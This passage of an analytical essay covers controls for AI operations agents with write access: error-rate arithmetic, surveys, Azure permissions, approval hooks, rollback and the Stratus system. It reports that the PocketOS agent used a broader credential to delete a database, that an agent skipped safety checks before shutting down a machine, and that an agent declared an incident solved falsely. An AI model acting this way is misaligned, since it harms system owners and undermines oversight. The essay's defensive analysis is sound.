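Many vendors and analysts conclude that control matters more than efficiency once an agent has write access, because a wrong action can harm a running system and create work for the people who have to repair it. The known cases show how much damage one wrong action can do, but not how often agents damage production systems.

### From wrong advice to wrong actions

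Wrong advice wastes an engineer's time and does further harm only if someone acts on it, as happened on Amazon's retail site. An agent with write access can restart the wrong service before anyone has read its diagnosis.

The damage can spread well beyond the service the agent changed. Suppose the agent in the payment incident restarts every payment replica at once. The restart empties every cache, so all lookups go to the database, and other services that share it slow down too.

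Christianson, chief product officer at the service management software vendor Xurrent, gives a more ordinary example in *Agentic AI, Realistic Expectations and the Future of IT Operations in 2026*. Adding memory to a virtual machine may require a restart, raise the bill or break a company's licensing policy. Often the machine did not need more memory, because the alert came from an application fault or another service.

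Several actions can also do harm together even if each is correct by its own rules. IBM's *Autonomy without accountability* describes a major sale during which a retailer's cloud adds capacity, its security systems tighten their controls and its monitoring tools start repairs. All of them work as designed, yet the site slows down and costs rise. This is only an illustration, as IBM names no retailer and gives no data, but something similar happened with conventional software in AWS's DNS outage.

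Speed makes such damage harder to contain. An agent that gets a turn every two minutes, as in SRE-Marathon, could make five changes in the ten minutes an engineer needs to wake up and log in, so the engineer could review those changes only after they were made.

By then the agent has also changed the system the engineer is diagnosing. Suppose it mistook the payment service's memory leak for a shortage of memory, doubled the memory limit and restarted every replica. The restarts erased the old memory contents, and the service will look healthy for hours. If the agent also changed a timeout, the engineer has to work out which symptoms come from the release and which from the agent's changes.

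An agent's average speed is a poor measure of these risks, because an agent that saves half an hour in most incidents may still do more harm than good if it occasionally causes a long outage.

### The break-even error rate

A short calculation shows how rare such errors have to be. Suppose each correct action saves $s$ minutes of degraded service compared with waiting for an engineer, and each wrong action adds $L$ minutes. If a fraction $p$ of the actions is wrong, the average saving per action is

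$$(1-p)\,s - p\,L$$

The agent breaks even when this equals zero, which gives

$$p = \frac{s}{s+L}$$

Above that rate, customers would be better off waiting for the engineer. The table assumes that a correct action saves 30 minutes.

| Time lost by one wrong action | Break-even error rate | Correct actions needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75% | Less than one |
| 1 hour | 33% | 2 |
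| 5 hours | 9.1% | 10 |
| 13 hours | 3.7% | 26 |

The Cost Explorer outage linked to Kiro reportedly lasted 13 hours. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and saves 30 minutes each time it is right. It would save an average of 25.5 minutes per action if each error wasted an hour, but lose an average of 10.5 minutes per action if each error wasted 13 hours.

The formula also shows which improvements help most. An agent that saves 30 minutes when it is right and loses 13 hours when it is wrong saves an average of 5.7 minutes per action at a 3% error rate. If its correct actions saved 40 minutes, the average would rise to 15.4 minutes. Halving the error rate would raise it to about 17.9. Limiting each error to one hour without changing the agent, for example with a quick rollback, would raise it to 27.3, close to the 30 minutes a perfect agent would save.

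This is the best argument for putting control first, but it depends on errors wasting a lot of time. If a wrong action wastes only ten minutes, the same agent already saves 28.8 minutes on average, and better controls could add very little. The team would gain more from a faster agent.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that every action either helps or harms, but many do neither. If only half of the agent's actions help, the break-even rate for 13-hour errors falls from 3.7% to 1.9%. For the same reason, test results don't give $p$ directly. Even at the best repair rate in SREGym, about a fifth of runs ended without a repair, but a failed repair may leave the service no worse than before.

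It also assumes the engineer never makes a mistake. If 1% of the engineer's actions cause a 13-hour outage, the agent breaks even at 4.7%.

Counting minutes treats all degraded service as equally bad. Suppose the original incident affects 5% of requests, while a wrong action takes the whole service down. One hour of that outage affects as many requests as 20 hours of the incident, so the break-even rate for a one-hour error falls from 33% to 2.4%. Minutes also don't measure lost data, which may still be missing after the service recovers.

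$L$ is an average, and a few large errors can dominate it. Suppose nine errors in ten lose ten minutes each and the tenth loses 13 hours. Then $L$ is 87 minutes and the break-even rate is 26%. A team that has seen only the small errors would calculate a break-even rate of 75%, and could trust an agent that does more harm than good.

An agent that performs well on average may still not be reliable enough. A 99.9% uptime target allows about 43 minutes of complete outage a month, so one 13-hour outage uses up about eighteen months of allowed downtime. Errors can also cluster, because an agent that relies on a faulty runbook may repeat the same mistake on every service the runbook covers.

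None of the vendors' savings figures gives $p$ or $L$ for production, so the formula cannot settle whether a particular product is worth using.

### What holds agents back, according to surveys

Some of the people responsible for agents cite control as a reason they don't use agents more. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) covers 919 senior leaders who work on agent projects at large companies. As barriers to production, 52% named security, privacy or compliance, and 51% named the difficulty of managing and monitoring agents. The most common technical difficulty, named by 45%, was setting clear rules for when an agent may act without approval.

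Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, says in its announcement, *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026), that enterprises are stalling because they cannot yet govern agents, not because they doubt AI. Its data show other obstacles too, with 44% of respondents naming a shortage of skills and 33% the lack of a clear business case.

Many AI projects in infrastructure and operations seem to have failed because the technology did not work well enough, whatever the controls around it. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders in late 2025, and 57% reported at least one failed AI project. They saw failures most often in automatic repair, self-healing infrastructure and workflows managed by agents, which need write access. Many said they had expected too much too fast, and 38% blamed poor or scarce data.

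Secondhand accounts can make governance look more dominant than the original research does. IBM cites Deloitte for the claim that accountability, transparency and risk management are the main barriers to scaling autonomous systems. But Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, names insufficient worker skills as the biggest barrier to integrating AI into existing workflows. Asked which AI risks worried them most, 73% of leaders chose data privacy and security, while 46% chose governance and oversight.

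Deloitte, which sells consulting, reports that governance lags behind the planned use of agents. Only 21% of the leaders it surveyed had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years. These answers cover whole companies, and half of the respondents worked outside IT. Gartner (2025) found similar doubts among 360 leaders responsible for business applications, of whom 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance for agents.

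In June and July 2026, Gartner surveyed 298 infrastructure and operations leaders in the US and UK. According to IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026), 57% called their governance weak, and only 15% had automatic circuit breakers to stop a runaway agent. In the past year, 95% had seen at least one agent-related incident, which could be anything from a wrong summary to an outage. Yet 70% believed their agents operated within safe boundaries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 65% believed this despite having seen an incident.

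The clearest support for the argument comes from Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), a report on more than 1,300 people who work with monitoring tools, which the company sells. Only 4–5% were sceptical about using AI for tasks such as spotting anomalies or finding root causes, but 15% were sceptical about letting it act on its own. Even so, 77% saw some value in autonomous action. The most common obstacle to using AI for critical tasks was having to supply too much context by hand (26%). Those who saw no value in autonomous action mainly worried that AI would break too much or fail to adapt.

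Riverbed, another monitoring vendor, found wider reluctance. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Technical specialists favoured supervision more than leaders did. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline, that the 77% "require" approval.

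### Change management came first

An experienced engineer could reply that nothing has shifted, since operations teams had change management and error budgets long before language models. The peer review that AWS introduced after the Cost Explorer outage is also an established practice. Autoscalers and Google's Decider already made fast, unattended changes without approval.

Agents are harder to review than conventional scripts. An engineer can read a script before release, test it and list the commands it can issue, but an agent composes its commands during the incident. A reviewer can approve only a range of possible changes in advance. To see the actual change before approving it, the reviewer has to be available when the agent proposes it.

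IBM's *From infrastructure as code to autonomous infrastructure operations* claims that most operating models were not designed for infrastructure changes at machine speed. This is too broad, since autoscalers already make such changes, but it is more convincing for changes that nobody specified beforehand. IBM quotes McKinsey, which calls the rise of agents a "transfer of decision rights". An agent makes part of the decision itself instead of only carrying out one that a person has already made, as a script does.

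### Who sells governance, and what buyers want

There is also reason to be suspicious of the companies making this argument, because they all benefit if customers believe that governance is the problem. Dynatrace, Riverbed and IBM sell tools for monitoring or managing automated systems, and Deloitte and Gartner sell advice. Itential's *Gartner Predicts 2026* uses Gartner's forecasts and the line "Governance Decides Who's Ready" to promote an automation platform.

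Buyers still want savings. Virtualization Review's *Survey* (2025) reports that 54% of infrastructure and operations leaders in a Gartner survey of 253 people were adopting AI mainly to cut costs. Half cited lack of budget as an obstacle, and 48% cited integration. Grafana Labs' respondents put cost first when choosing monitoring tools. In Dynatrace's survey of agent projects, 50% gave priority to internal efficiency, 48% to security and risk management, and 35% to compliance.

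These answers are compatible because a company can buy an agent to save money and still refuse it write access until it trusts the controls. Vendors differ in how much they let agents do by default. AWS charges by the second and would probably earn more if its agent did more, but by default it turns off actions that change resources. Microsoft sets new response plans to Autonomous.

Companies still buy agents for efficiency, so it goes too far to claim that control has replaced it. Control affects how much authority companies will grant agents, and so far they have granted little. InfoCom's *Gartner* (2026) reports Gartner's estimate that almost no organisations used agents in IT operations with minimal human involvement in 2026, so much of the concern in these surveys is about authority that agents do not yet have.

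### The cost of waiting for approval

Control also slows recovery, since the service stays degraded while an agent waits for approval. Google automated its database failovers because waiting for a person would have taken too long.

The break-even calculation can include this delay. Suppose approval adds $w$ minutes to every action and reviewers catch a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones. Approval saves time overall if

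$$p\,c\,L > w$$

Suppose approval delays each action by ten minutes and reviewers catch half of the errors. If each error wastes 13 hours, approval is worthwhile once more than 2.6% of actions are wrong. If each error wastes one hour, the threshold rises to 33%. An unsupervised agent also stops being useful at that rate, so in the one-hour case, approval would take more time than it saves for any agent worth running unsupervised.

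The approval delay depends on who is available. An engineer at a desk might approve a restart in a minute, but one who has to wake up and read the evidence might need 30 minutes, which is all the time that a correct action saves in the example.

Human approval may partly explain why some savings have been disappointing. Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering 2026* (2026), a survey of 919 leaders in reliability, platform engineering and IT operations, found that AI reduced costs and repair times less than they had expected. The same teams were prioritizing visibility and human oversight over more automation. The survey does not establish that this oversight limited the gains, and Dynatrace attributes the shortfall to poorly connected tools and data.

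None of the survey results above measures how many minutes approval adds to an outage. A team can measure this from its own records by comparing when the agent proposed each action with when someone approved it. A ten-minute wait is much easier to justify before changing a shared database than before restarting one of ten replicas.

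## Who decides whether an agent's action may run?

An agent can restart a payment replica only if its account has permission to restart that service. The approval rules must also allow that particular restart, either immediately or after a person agrees.

Azure SRE Agent, for example, separates the two. The table shows what Microsoft says the agent does when an action would change something.

| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
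|---|---|---|
| The agent has permission | Asks for approval, then makes the change | Makes the change and reports it |
| The agent lacks permission | Asks for approval, then for temporary access | Asks for temporary access |

An agent cannot take an action in either mode without the necessary permission. If someone sets a response plan to Autonomous by mistake, an agent with read-only permissions still cannot restart anything until an administrator steps in. An agent with broad permissions lacks this protection, so the same mistake is enough to let it act unattended.

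### Run modes

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how many modes there are. A page from the product's preview lists Read-only, Review and Autonomous. The newest description lists only Review and Autonomous, though ReadOnly still appears in the repair instructions. Under the newer scheme, a team makes an agent read-only by giving it no permission to change anything.

Setting the agent's overall mode to Review used to prevent any response plan from being Autonomous. Microsoft later made the overall mode a default for plans and tasks that have no mode of their own, so setting the agent to Review no longer means that every plan needs approval.

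According to Microsoft, an ordinary user who creates a scheduled task through the API still cannot choose a mode above the overall one. This restriction applies only when the task is created, so lowering the overall mode later does not affect existing tasks.

In Review mode, the agent asks before it changes Azure infrastructure, but it can send an email, post in Teams or query an outside data source without asking. A wrong message could do harm, for example by telling support staff that payments work again when customers still cannot pay.

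Only people with the Administrator role can approve a change. If the on-call engineer does not have that role, the agent has to wait for someone who does. A team can avoid the wait by making every on-call engineer an administrator, but that would also let them rewrite the rules that restrict the agent.

### Permissions and identities

Organizations usually set permissions by the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. An agent that looks after the payment service may need to restart, scale and roll back that service, but it does not need access to storage or user accounts. The cloud platform enforces these limits, so if the agent misdiagnoses a fault and tries to replace a disk, the command fails.

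Least privilege is easier to apply when each agent has its own account. Azure creates one with every agent, called a managed identity, and nobody has to store a password for it. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels. A Reader agent can view resources, logs and metrics in the resource groups the team selects. A Privileged agent also gets write roles for the types of resource in each group. This is convenient but broader than least privilege, because an agent meant for one container application can change every container application in the group. Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource and granting access to a whole subscription only for development and testing.

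Even a Reader agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings across the subscription, because one of the roles it always receives allows this. The agent needs that role to manage the alerts it is working on, but if it closes the wrong alert, a failing service may go unnoticed.

A separate identity also makes the audit log more useful, since an auditor cannot tell an agent's actions from an engineer's if both use the same account. In late 2026 Microsoft gave its agent its own identity in Entra, the company's identity service. When the agent works on AWS, it takes on a role there, and AWS's audit log can record its calls under a session name. That name stays the same across investigations, so an auditor can see which agent made a call but may have to compare times to find out which incident it belonged to.

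When the agent's managed identity lacks a permission, an administrator can let the agent use their credentials. The agent first tries the command with its own identity and receives an authorisation error. It then shows a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action". If the administrator clicks it, the agent reruns the command with the administrator's credentials, and the result names the person who authorised it. The agent then goes back to its own identity.

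This lets a team keep an agent at Reader level and still use it for an occasional repair. But that one operation is limited only by the administrator's permissions, which may be far wider than any the team would give an agent. The administrator has to read the command itself to know what it will do, because the scope shown in the message may name only Azure's general management interface.

### Credentials that work once

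Narrow permissions offer little protection if the agent can find a more powerful credential, as the PocketOS agent did. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes how Microsoft redesigned its agent to reduce this risk after a year in production.

In the new design, the programs that the agent runs never hold the credentials they use. A program that needs to log in somewhere receives a placeholder. A proxy handles all traffic leaving the agent's environment and replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. An agent with a placeholder for pushing a change to one branch of a code repository cannot use it to access another repository or to administer the first.

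Someone may still have left a password in a configuration file or a log that the agent can read. Microsoft was testing a filter to remove such secrets before they reach the model. Until such a filter works reliably, the older remedy is to keep secrets out of files and limit each token to the permissions it needs. PocketOS would not have lost its database if its token for domain names had been unable to delete storage.

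A whole team usually shares one agent, so its designers also have to consider who is making each request. Suppose a junior engineer may view the payment database but not resize it, while the agent may do both. If the agent carries out every request it receives, the junior engineer can resize the database by asking the agent to do it. Mehta proposes that the agent may narrow the authority of the person making a request but never widen it. People with read-only access can then watch the agent, ordinary users can chat with it, and only administrators can approve high-privilege actions. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four built-in roles for this purpose.

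Outsiders can influence what appears in logs and alerts, so telemetry can carry hostile instructions, and an agent's designers must treat it as untrusted.

### Tools and written rules

With an unrestricted command line, an agent can write any command, and software that applies rules to those commands has to determine from the text what each one will do. A typed tool accepts only certain inputs. For example, a team could build a restart tool that takes the name of a service and a number of replicas from one to three. A program can check both inputs before the tool runs, and the agent cannot use the tool to delete a disk.

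The drawback is that someone has to build and maintain a tool for every action. An unfamiliar incident may need a tool that nobody has built, and unfamiliar incidents are the main reason to use an agent.

Azure SRE Agent is closer to the free command line, although it divides commands into read tools and write tools. This division can misclassify a command. A cost-reporting prototype on Microsoft's blog has to use the write tool to fetch spending data because of the request's technical form, even though fetching the data changes nothing. In Review mode, an administrator might therefore have to approve a request that only reads data. If the team allowed the whole write tool to avoid such approvals, it would also allow restarts and resizes.

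Teams can restrict tools further with policy as code, which means writing the rules in a file that a program enforces. The team can review and test such a file like any other code, and the model cannot talk itself out of it. In Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a rule can allow a tool, require approval for it or deny it. A team could write this policy for Kubernetes, where kubectl is the standard command-line program:

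```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["RunKubectlReadCommand(kubectl get *)"],
    "ask": ["RunKubectlWriteCommand(kubectl rollout restart *)"],
    "deny": ["RunKubectlWriteCommand(kubectl delete *)"]
  }
}
```

The agent can now list the state of the system freely and cannot delete anything with that tool. The second rule, "ask", makes it wait for approval before a restart only in Review mode, though most people would read the file as always requiring approval. In Autonomous mode, the system approves the restart automatically, so the rule has no effect on a response plan that still has the default setting.

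An "allow" rule also takes priority over an "ask" rule, even in Review mode, and any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation. Microsoft intends this for tools the user has already checked. But someone who lacks the role to approve a restart can apparently use such a rule to skip the approval, unless an administrator has denied the tool for everyone. The agent would still need permission to restart the service.

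A team can make an autonomous agent wait for a person by using a hook, a check that runs before or after the agent uses a tool. *Agent Hooks* (Vineela-Suri, March 2026) presents hooks as a way to enforce quality standards, prevent dangerous operations and keep an audit trail. If a hook that runs before a restart returns "ask", the agent waits for approval in either mode.

Hooks have their own traps, which Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* documents in detail:

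- If a hook crashes, the tool call goes ahead by default. An administrator has to choose the setting that blocks it.
- A team can write a hook as a script or as a prompt for a language model. Only a script can make the agent ask. If the model returns the same answer, the system treats it as no objection.
- A hook that returns an explicit "allow" overrides every policy rule, including a global "deny". Only administrators can create hooks, and the system logs each override.
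- A hook that searches for forbidden commands catches only the forms its author thought of, so Microsoft warns against treating such a list as a security boundary.

A team could easily write a sensible rule that has no effect. It can test the rule by asking the agent to restart something harmless in each mode and checking whether the agent stops.

### Separating reading from writing

Yang and colleagues built the division between reading and writing into their system, AOI, which has four agents with different rights.

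| Agent | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Forms hypotheses and decides what happens next | Run any command or see raw output |
| Probe | Runs read-only commands | Change the system |
| Executor | Makes changes from a list of permitted commands | Run a command that is not on the list |
| Compressor | Summarises the output for the Observer | Run any command |

In the payment incident, the Observer would request memory figures from the Probe and receive a summary from the Compressor. If the Observer chose a rollback, it would instruct the Executor, which could run one more read-only check before making the change. All actions go into a log.

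With this design, a mistake during the investigation cannot change the system. The design offers less protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the Observer decides when the evidence is sufficient. If the Observer concludes that a healthy service needs a restart, and restarts are on the list, the Executor will restart it. The Observer also depends on the Compressor's summaries, and cannot go back to the original output if the Compressor drops the log line about an invalid password.

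The paper attributes AOI's lead over the best earlier system on AIOpsLab to its separation of permissions. But AOI also stores and summarises evidence in its own way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate permissions. The separation exists for safety, so it should also reduce harmful changes, but the score counts only solved tasks.

AWS makes a similar division within one agent, which uses one role to investigate and another to make approved changes. Azure SRE Agent uses one identity for both. At the Privileged level, it has write access throughout the investigation, and only the run mode and written rules keep it from using that access.

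AWS's design is safer if a rule is wrong or missing, but the agent cannot repair a service while everyone is asleep. An Azure team can approximate the AWS design by keeping the agent at Reader level and lending it an administrator's credentials for each change.

### A policy for five actions

The table below shows one possible policy for an agent that looks after the payment service. The agent may read logs and metrics without approval in either environment.

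| Action | Staging | Production | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of ten replicas | Run | Run if the other nine are healthy, otherwise ask | Nine replicas can carry the load, so a needless restart costs little |
| Add up to five replicas | Run | Run if the database has connections to spare, otherwise ask | The team can remove them again, but they could overload the database |
| Roll back the latest release | Run | Ask | The older version may lack a security fix or be unable to read current data |
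| Delete a storage volume | Ask | Forbid | The data may be gone for good |
| Give an account a new role | Forbid | Forbid | The agent could widen its own permissions |

The first two rows are more permissive than Microsoft's advice to use Review for all production incidents. The break-even calculation supports them, since a ten-minute wait can do more harm than wrongly restarting one replica. A team that has just installed its agent might still prefer to approve every action at first.

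A deletion on staging needs approval because the agent may be wrong about which environment it is in. According to the PocketOS agent's own later account, it acted on the assumption that its deletion would affect only staging. A rule that allowed the agent to delete freely on staging would not have stopped it if the rule relied on the agent's own assessment. A person might have stopped the deletion after seeing the name of the volume.

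Separate identities are a better protection than either rule. If the staging agent has no permissions in production, a command sent to a production volume by mistake fails. Teams may need separate permissions anyway, because some approval settings apply to both environments alike. Microsoft's connector for AWS, for example, uses the same tool approvals for every AWS account a team connects. If a team wants the agent to restart services freely in its staging account but not in production, it has to set this up through the roles in each account.

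The conditions in the first two rows are also harder to enforce than they look, because a rule that matches the text of a command cannot count healthy replicas or free database connections. A hook could count them if its script can get current figures, and so could a typed tool with the check built in.

### Does human approval catch mistakes?

Human approval helps only if the reviewer rejects enough of the agent's wrong proposals. Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, each error wastes 13 hours, and approval takes ten minutes. Reviewers who catch half of the errors save an average of 19.5 minutes per action, nearly twice the length of the wait. Reviewers who catch one in five save only 7.8 minutes, which is less than the wait, so the service would be better off without them. Reviewers need to catch about 26% of the errors to break even.

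Neither the audit of 22 research systems nor Microsoft's figures show how well real reviewers perform, so doubts about them are based mostly on experience with earlier kinds of automation.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with the hardest cases. The operator also has to watch a system that is usually right, which people do badly over long periods. Because skills fade without practice, the operator is least prepared when the automation fails. Bainbridge argued from what psychologists knew at the time, and her paper offers no measurements that would apply to an engineer who approves restarts.

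All three problems could affect operations agents. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. The Amazon engineer who followed outdated advice from an AI tool may have shown this bias.

The design of an approval request can make this bias worse. In Microsoft's prod-api example, the agent lists only evidence for a restart and does not mention that the fault may be a leak. An engineer who has just woken up therefore sees only reasons to click "Approve". A better request would include the strongest competing explanation and the check that could rule it out.

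The second problem is approval fatigue, which can make reviewers less reliable as the agent improves. An engineer who reviews ten proposals a week from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time will see a bad one about every two weeks. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, that becomes about every ten weeks. By then the engineer has approved around a hundred proposals in a row, and reading the next one carefully seems like a waste of time.

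This weakens Microsoft's advice to watch an agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the ones that engineers always approve to Autonomous. Engineers may approve every restart because every restart was right, or because they stopped reading the proposals. The approval record looks the same in both cases. The time between proposal and approval would help to distinguish them, since an engineer who approves within three seconds can't have checked the memory graphs. A team could also mix in a few deliberately wrong proposals, with the actions disabled, and count how many its engineers reject.

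The third problem, loss of skill, would take longer to appear. Engineers learn how a system fails by repairing it. If the agent handles the memory leaks and bad releases, new engineers get little practice before their first serious outage, when dozens of alerts arrive at once and the agent may not help much. Teams could have engineers handle some routine incidents without the agent, though these repairs would be slower.

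### Approval for irreversible actions only

One answer to these problems is to ask people less often. Mehta considers human review the right control for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still running the system "one click at a time". Approving only the overall plan is no solution either, because all the agent's later actions then go unchecked.

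The break-even calculation partly supports his view. Approval takes more time than it saves when errors are easy to repair, so it is worthwhile mainly where a single error would do serious damage, and deleting data is the clearest example.

Expected damage is a better criterion than reversibility alone, and it depends on the state of the system as much as on the command. A restart is irreversible, but restarting one replica of ten is usually harmless. An engineer can undo a wrong change to a shared timeout in seconds, but that does not recover the payments that failed in the meantime.

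Microsoft is building a separate program to screen agents' actions before they run. It scores each proposed action on what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current and confirmed. Low-risk actions go ahead, and the others wait for a person. An earlier failure shows why the evidence matters. An agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The shutdown would have been acceptable after all five, but the logging service became unavailable after the third. Instead of stopping, the agent relied on its memory of a similar case and shut the machine down.

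Mehta calls this part of the design the least settled. He writes that, for now, every change in production needs human approval and deletions are blocked. This is hard to reconcile with the product's documentation, in which Autonomous mode needs no approval and new response plans start in that mode. He may be describing how Microsoft runs its own agent, in which case the company applies stricter controls to its own systems than it sets by default for customers.

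The scoring program can also be wrong, and a dangerous action that it rates as low-risk never reaches a reviewer. Selective approval is safer than asking every time if the program misses fewer dangerous actions than an engineer who has approved the last hundred proposals would. Engineers would be more likely to read each request carefully if they received fewer of them. But they would still lose skills when the agent handles the routine incidents, and the remaining requests would be the difficult ones.

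## How can a wrong action be caught, undone or stopped?

Some wrong actions will get past the approval rules and the people who apply them. The harm depends on how many customers an action affects before anyone notices and whether the team can reverse it.

Zhao and colleagues recommend safeguards even after a change has been previewed and, if required, approved. The system should first make the change on a small scale, then roll it back if the result doesn't meet conditions the team set beforehand. An agent that acts without approval also needs a kill switch.

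### One rollback, step by step

In the payment incident, the agent tries to return ten replicas to the previous release. Bilal and colleagues consider such a step safe if the current state of the service meets a set of formal conditions, which the surrounding system checks before the action proceeds. Here the conditions might be that at least nine replicas are healthy and that the old release can read the current data.

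The next step is a dry run, in which Kubernetes can process a command and return the result without saving it. This exposes a misspelled service name or an invalid setting. A dry run doesn't start the old release, so it can't show whether that release works.

The agent then rolls back one replica, which engineers call a canary. If traffic is spread evenly across the replicas, a bad release now affects only a tenth of payments. A larger service might next change all its replicas in one zone, a separately powered part of the cloud provider's region, before changing the rest.

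The team should choose the success condition in advance and base it on customers' requests. For example, it could require that 99.9% of the canary's payments succeed over ten minutes. At ten million requests a month, one replica handles about 230 in that time, so a single failed request is enough to fail the test. A healthy release that fails one request in a thousand would fail the test about 20% of the time, and a release that fails five times as many requests would pass about 31% of the time. A longer test is more reliable, but the other nine replicas keep leaking memory while it runs.

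If the canary fails, a program outside the model should put the replica back on the newer release, because the model might continue anyway. Microsoft's agent, for example, shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks.

A cap on actions per hour limits the damage when an agent keeps repeating a mistake. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving each tool a budget and adding rules that stop loops. With a cap of two changes an hour, an engineer who needs ten minutes to log in finds at most two changes to review. If a leaking service needs a third restart, the agent has probably misdiagnosed it, so reaching the cap should also alert an engineer. The cap also needs to account for the size of each change, because one change to a setting that fifty services share can do more harm than fifty restarts.

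A stop switch should remove the agent's write access without relying on the agent to obey. Stopping halfway through a change can be dangerous, though. If an upgrade first shuts down every replica and the switch takes effect before the agent starts them again, the service stays down. The switch should therefore block new changes and let a separate program reverse the unfinished one. Kubernetes also keeps working towards the last state the agent declared, so if the agent set the number of replicas to 50 by mistake, Kubernetes will keep starting them after the agent has stopped.

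### Why a successful command is not a recovery

A platform reports success when it has accepted or carried out a command. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between sending a call, committing the change on the remote system, and achieving the effect the task requires.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that was running the wrong program file. Every container had started and looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The agent corrected the file, and all 120 requests in the next test succeeded. In another run, the agent blamed the network and declared the incident solved before it had changed anything. All 117 test requests failed because the databases had lost their storage.

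Stratus, the agent in these examples, checks whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the system's components are healthy. Each check can miss a failure, so the agent stops only when all three pass.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake. If a change succeeds but its confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again may make the change twice. Sah and colleagues deliberately dropped the confirmation in 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a bank transfer. With two small open models, agents that simply retried duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In the five tasks with no protection against repeats, all 400 trials produced duplicates. Because the researchers caused every loss, these figures don't estimate how often duplicates occur in production.

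An idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, eliminated duplicates in the two payment tasks. These keys work only if the server supports them, and it did in only three of the 12 tasks.

An operations agent can often avoid applying the same change twice by requesting a final state, such as a total number of replicas. If a service has 10 replicas and the agent sends a request for five more twice, the service ends up with 20. Sending a request for a total of 15 twice leaves it with 15.

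### How Stratus limits the damage

Chen and colleagues presented Stratus, a system of four agents, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. The detection agent finds a failure and the diagnosis agent looks for its cause, both with read-only access. The mitigation agent plans and executes a repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. Ordinary code determines which agent runs next. Yang and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that Stratus couples reasoning too tightly with execution.

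The mitigation agent works in transactions, which are groups of commands that Stratus keeps or reverses as a whole. To decide which, it calculates the severity of the system's state $s$:

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Severity is calculated from the numbers of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines, each with its own weight. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

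Stratus records the state before the transaction, runs the commands and calculates the severity again. It keeps the changes if

$$\mu(s_{\text{after}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{before}})$$

and otherwise restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee Transactional Non-Regression. Outside a transaction, severity never exceeds its level when Stratus detected the failure. The proof goes one step at a time. Reading changes nothing, a transaction that Stratus keeps has not raised the severity, and an undo returns the system to its earlier state. No step can therefore push severity above the starting level.

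Severity can still rise during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade shuts a service down, patches it and starts it again, and severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11. With a faulty version, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and Stratus restores the state with severity 15.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **One writer:** only one agent can change the system at a time.
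- **Faithful undo:** an undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- **Bounded risk:** a transaction contains a limited number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

To undo changes, Stratus keeps a stack of records, each identifying a change and the state before it. The undo agent works from the newest record to the oldest. It only has to declare the old state, and Kubernetes restores it. Stratus rejects destructive actions that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

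The table shows how often Stratus repaired the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and what happened without undo or retries.

| Agent, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus with undo and retries | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Stratus with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Stratus with one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the previous one had left. On ITBench, undo made no difference, because restarting containers was enough to clear eight of the problems.

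The AIOpsLab result is promising, but it comes from only 13 problems. It is also the best of five results at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The other four ranged from 33.3% to 56.4%, and two were no better than the earlier agent's 46.2%. With two other models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, Stratus solved only 23.1% of the problems.

Retries also take time. Stratus averaged 812 seconds per problem on AIOpsLab, compared with 73 seconds with one attempt. It needed at least one retry in more than 80% of problems and at least five retries in more than 30%.

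### A scaling change that fails

The service from the earlier scaling example has ten replicas at 90% CPU, but this time it has no autoscaler. Each replica opens 20 database connections, and the database accepts at most 200. In this illustration, each alert adds 1 to the severity and each broken service agreement adds 3. The service has two alerts, for high CPU and slow payments, and one broken agreement, on response time, so the severity is 5.

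| Step | Replicas | Connections needed | Effect on customers | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 200 | Slow payments | 5 |
| First attempt: scale to 15 | 15 | 300 | A third of requests fail | 9 |
| Undo: return to 10 | 10 | 200 | Slow payments | 5 |
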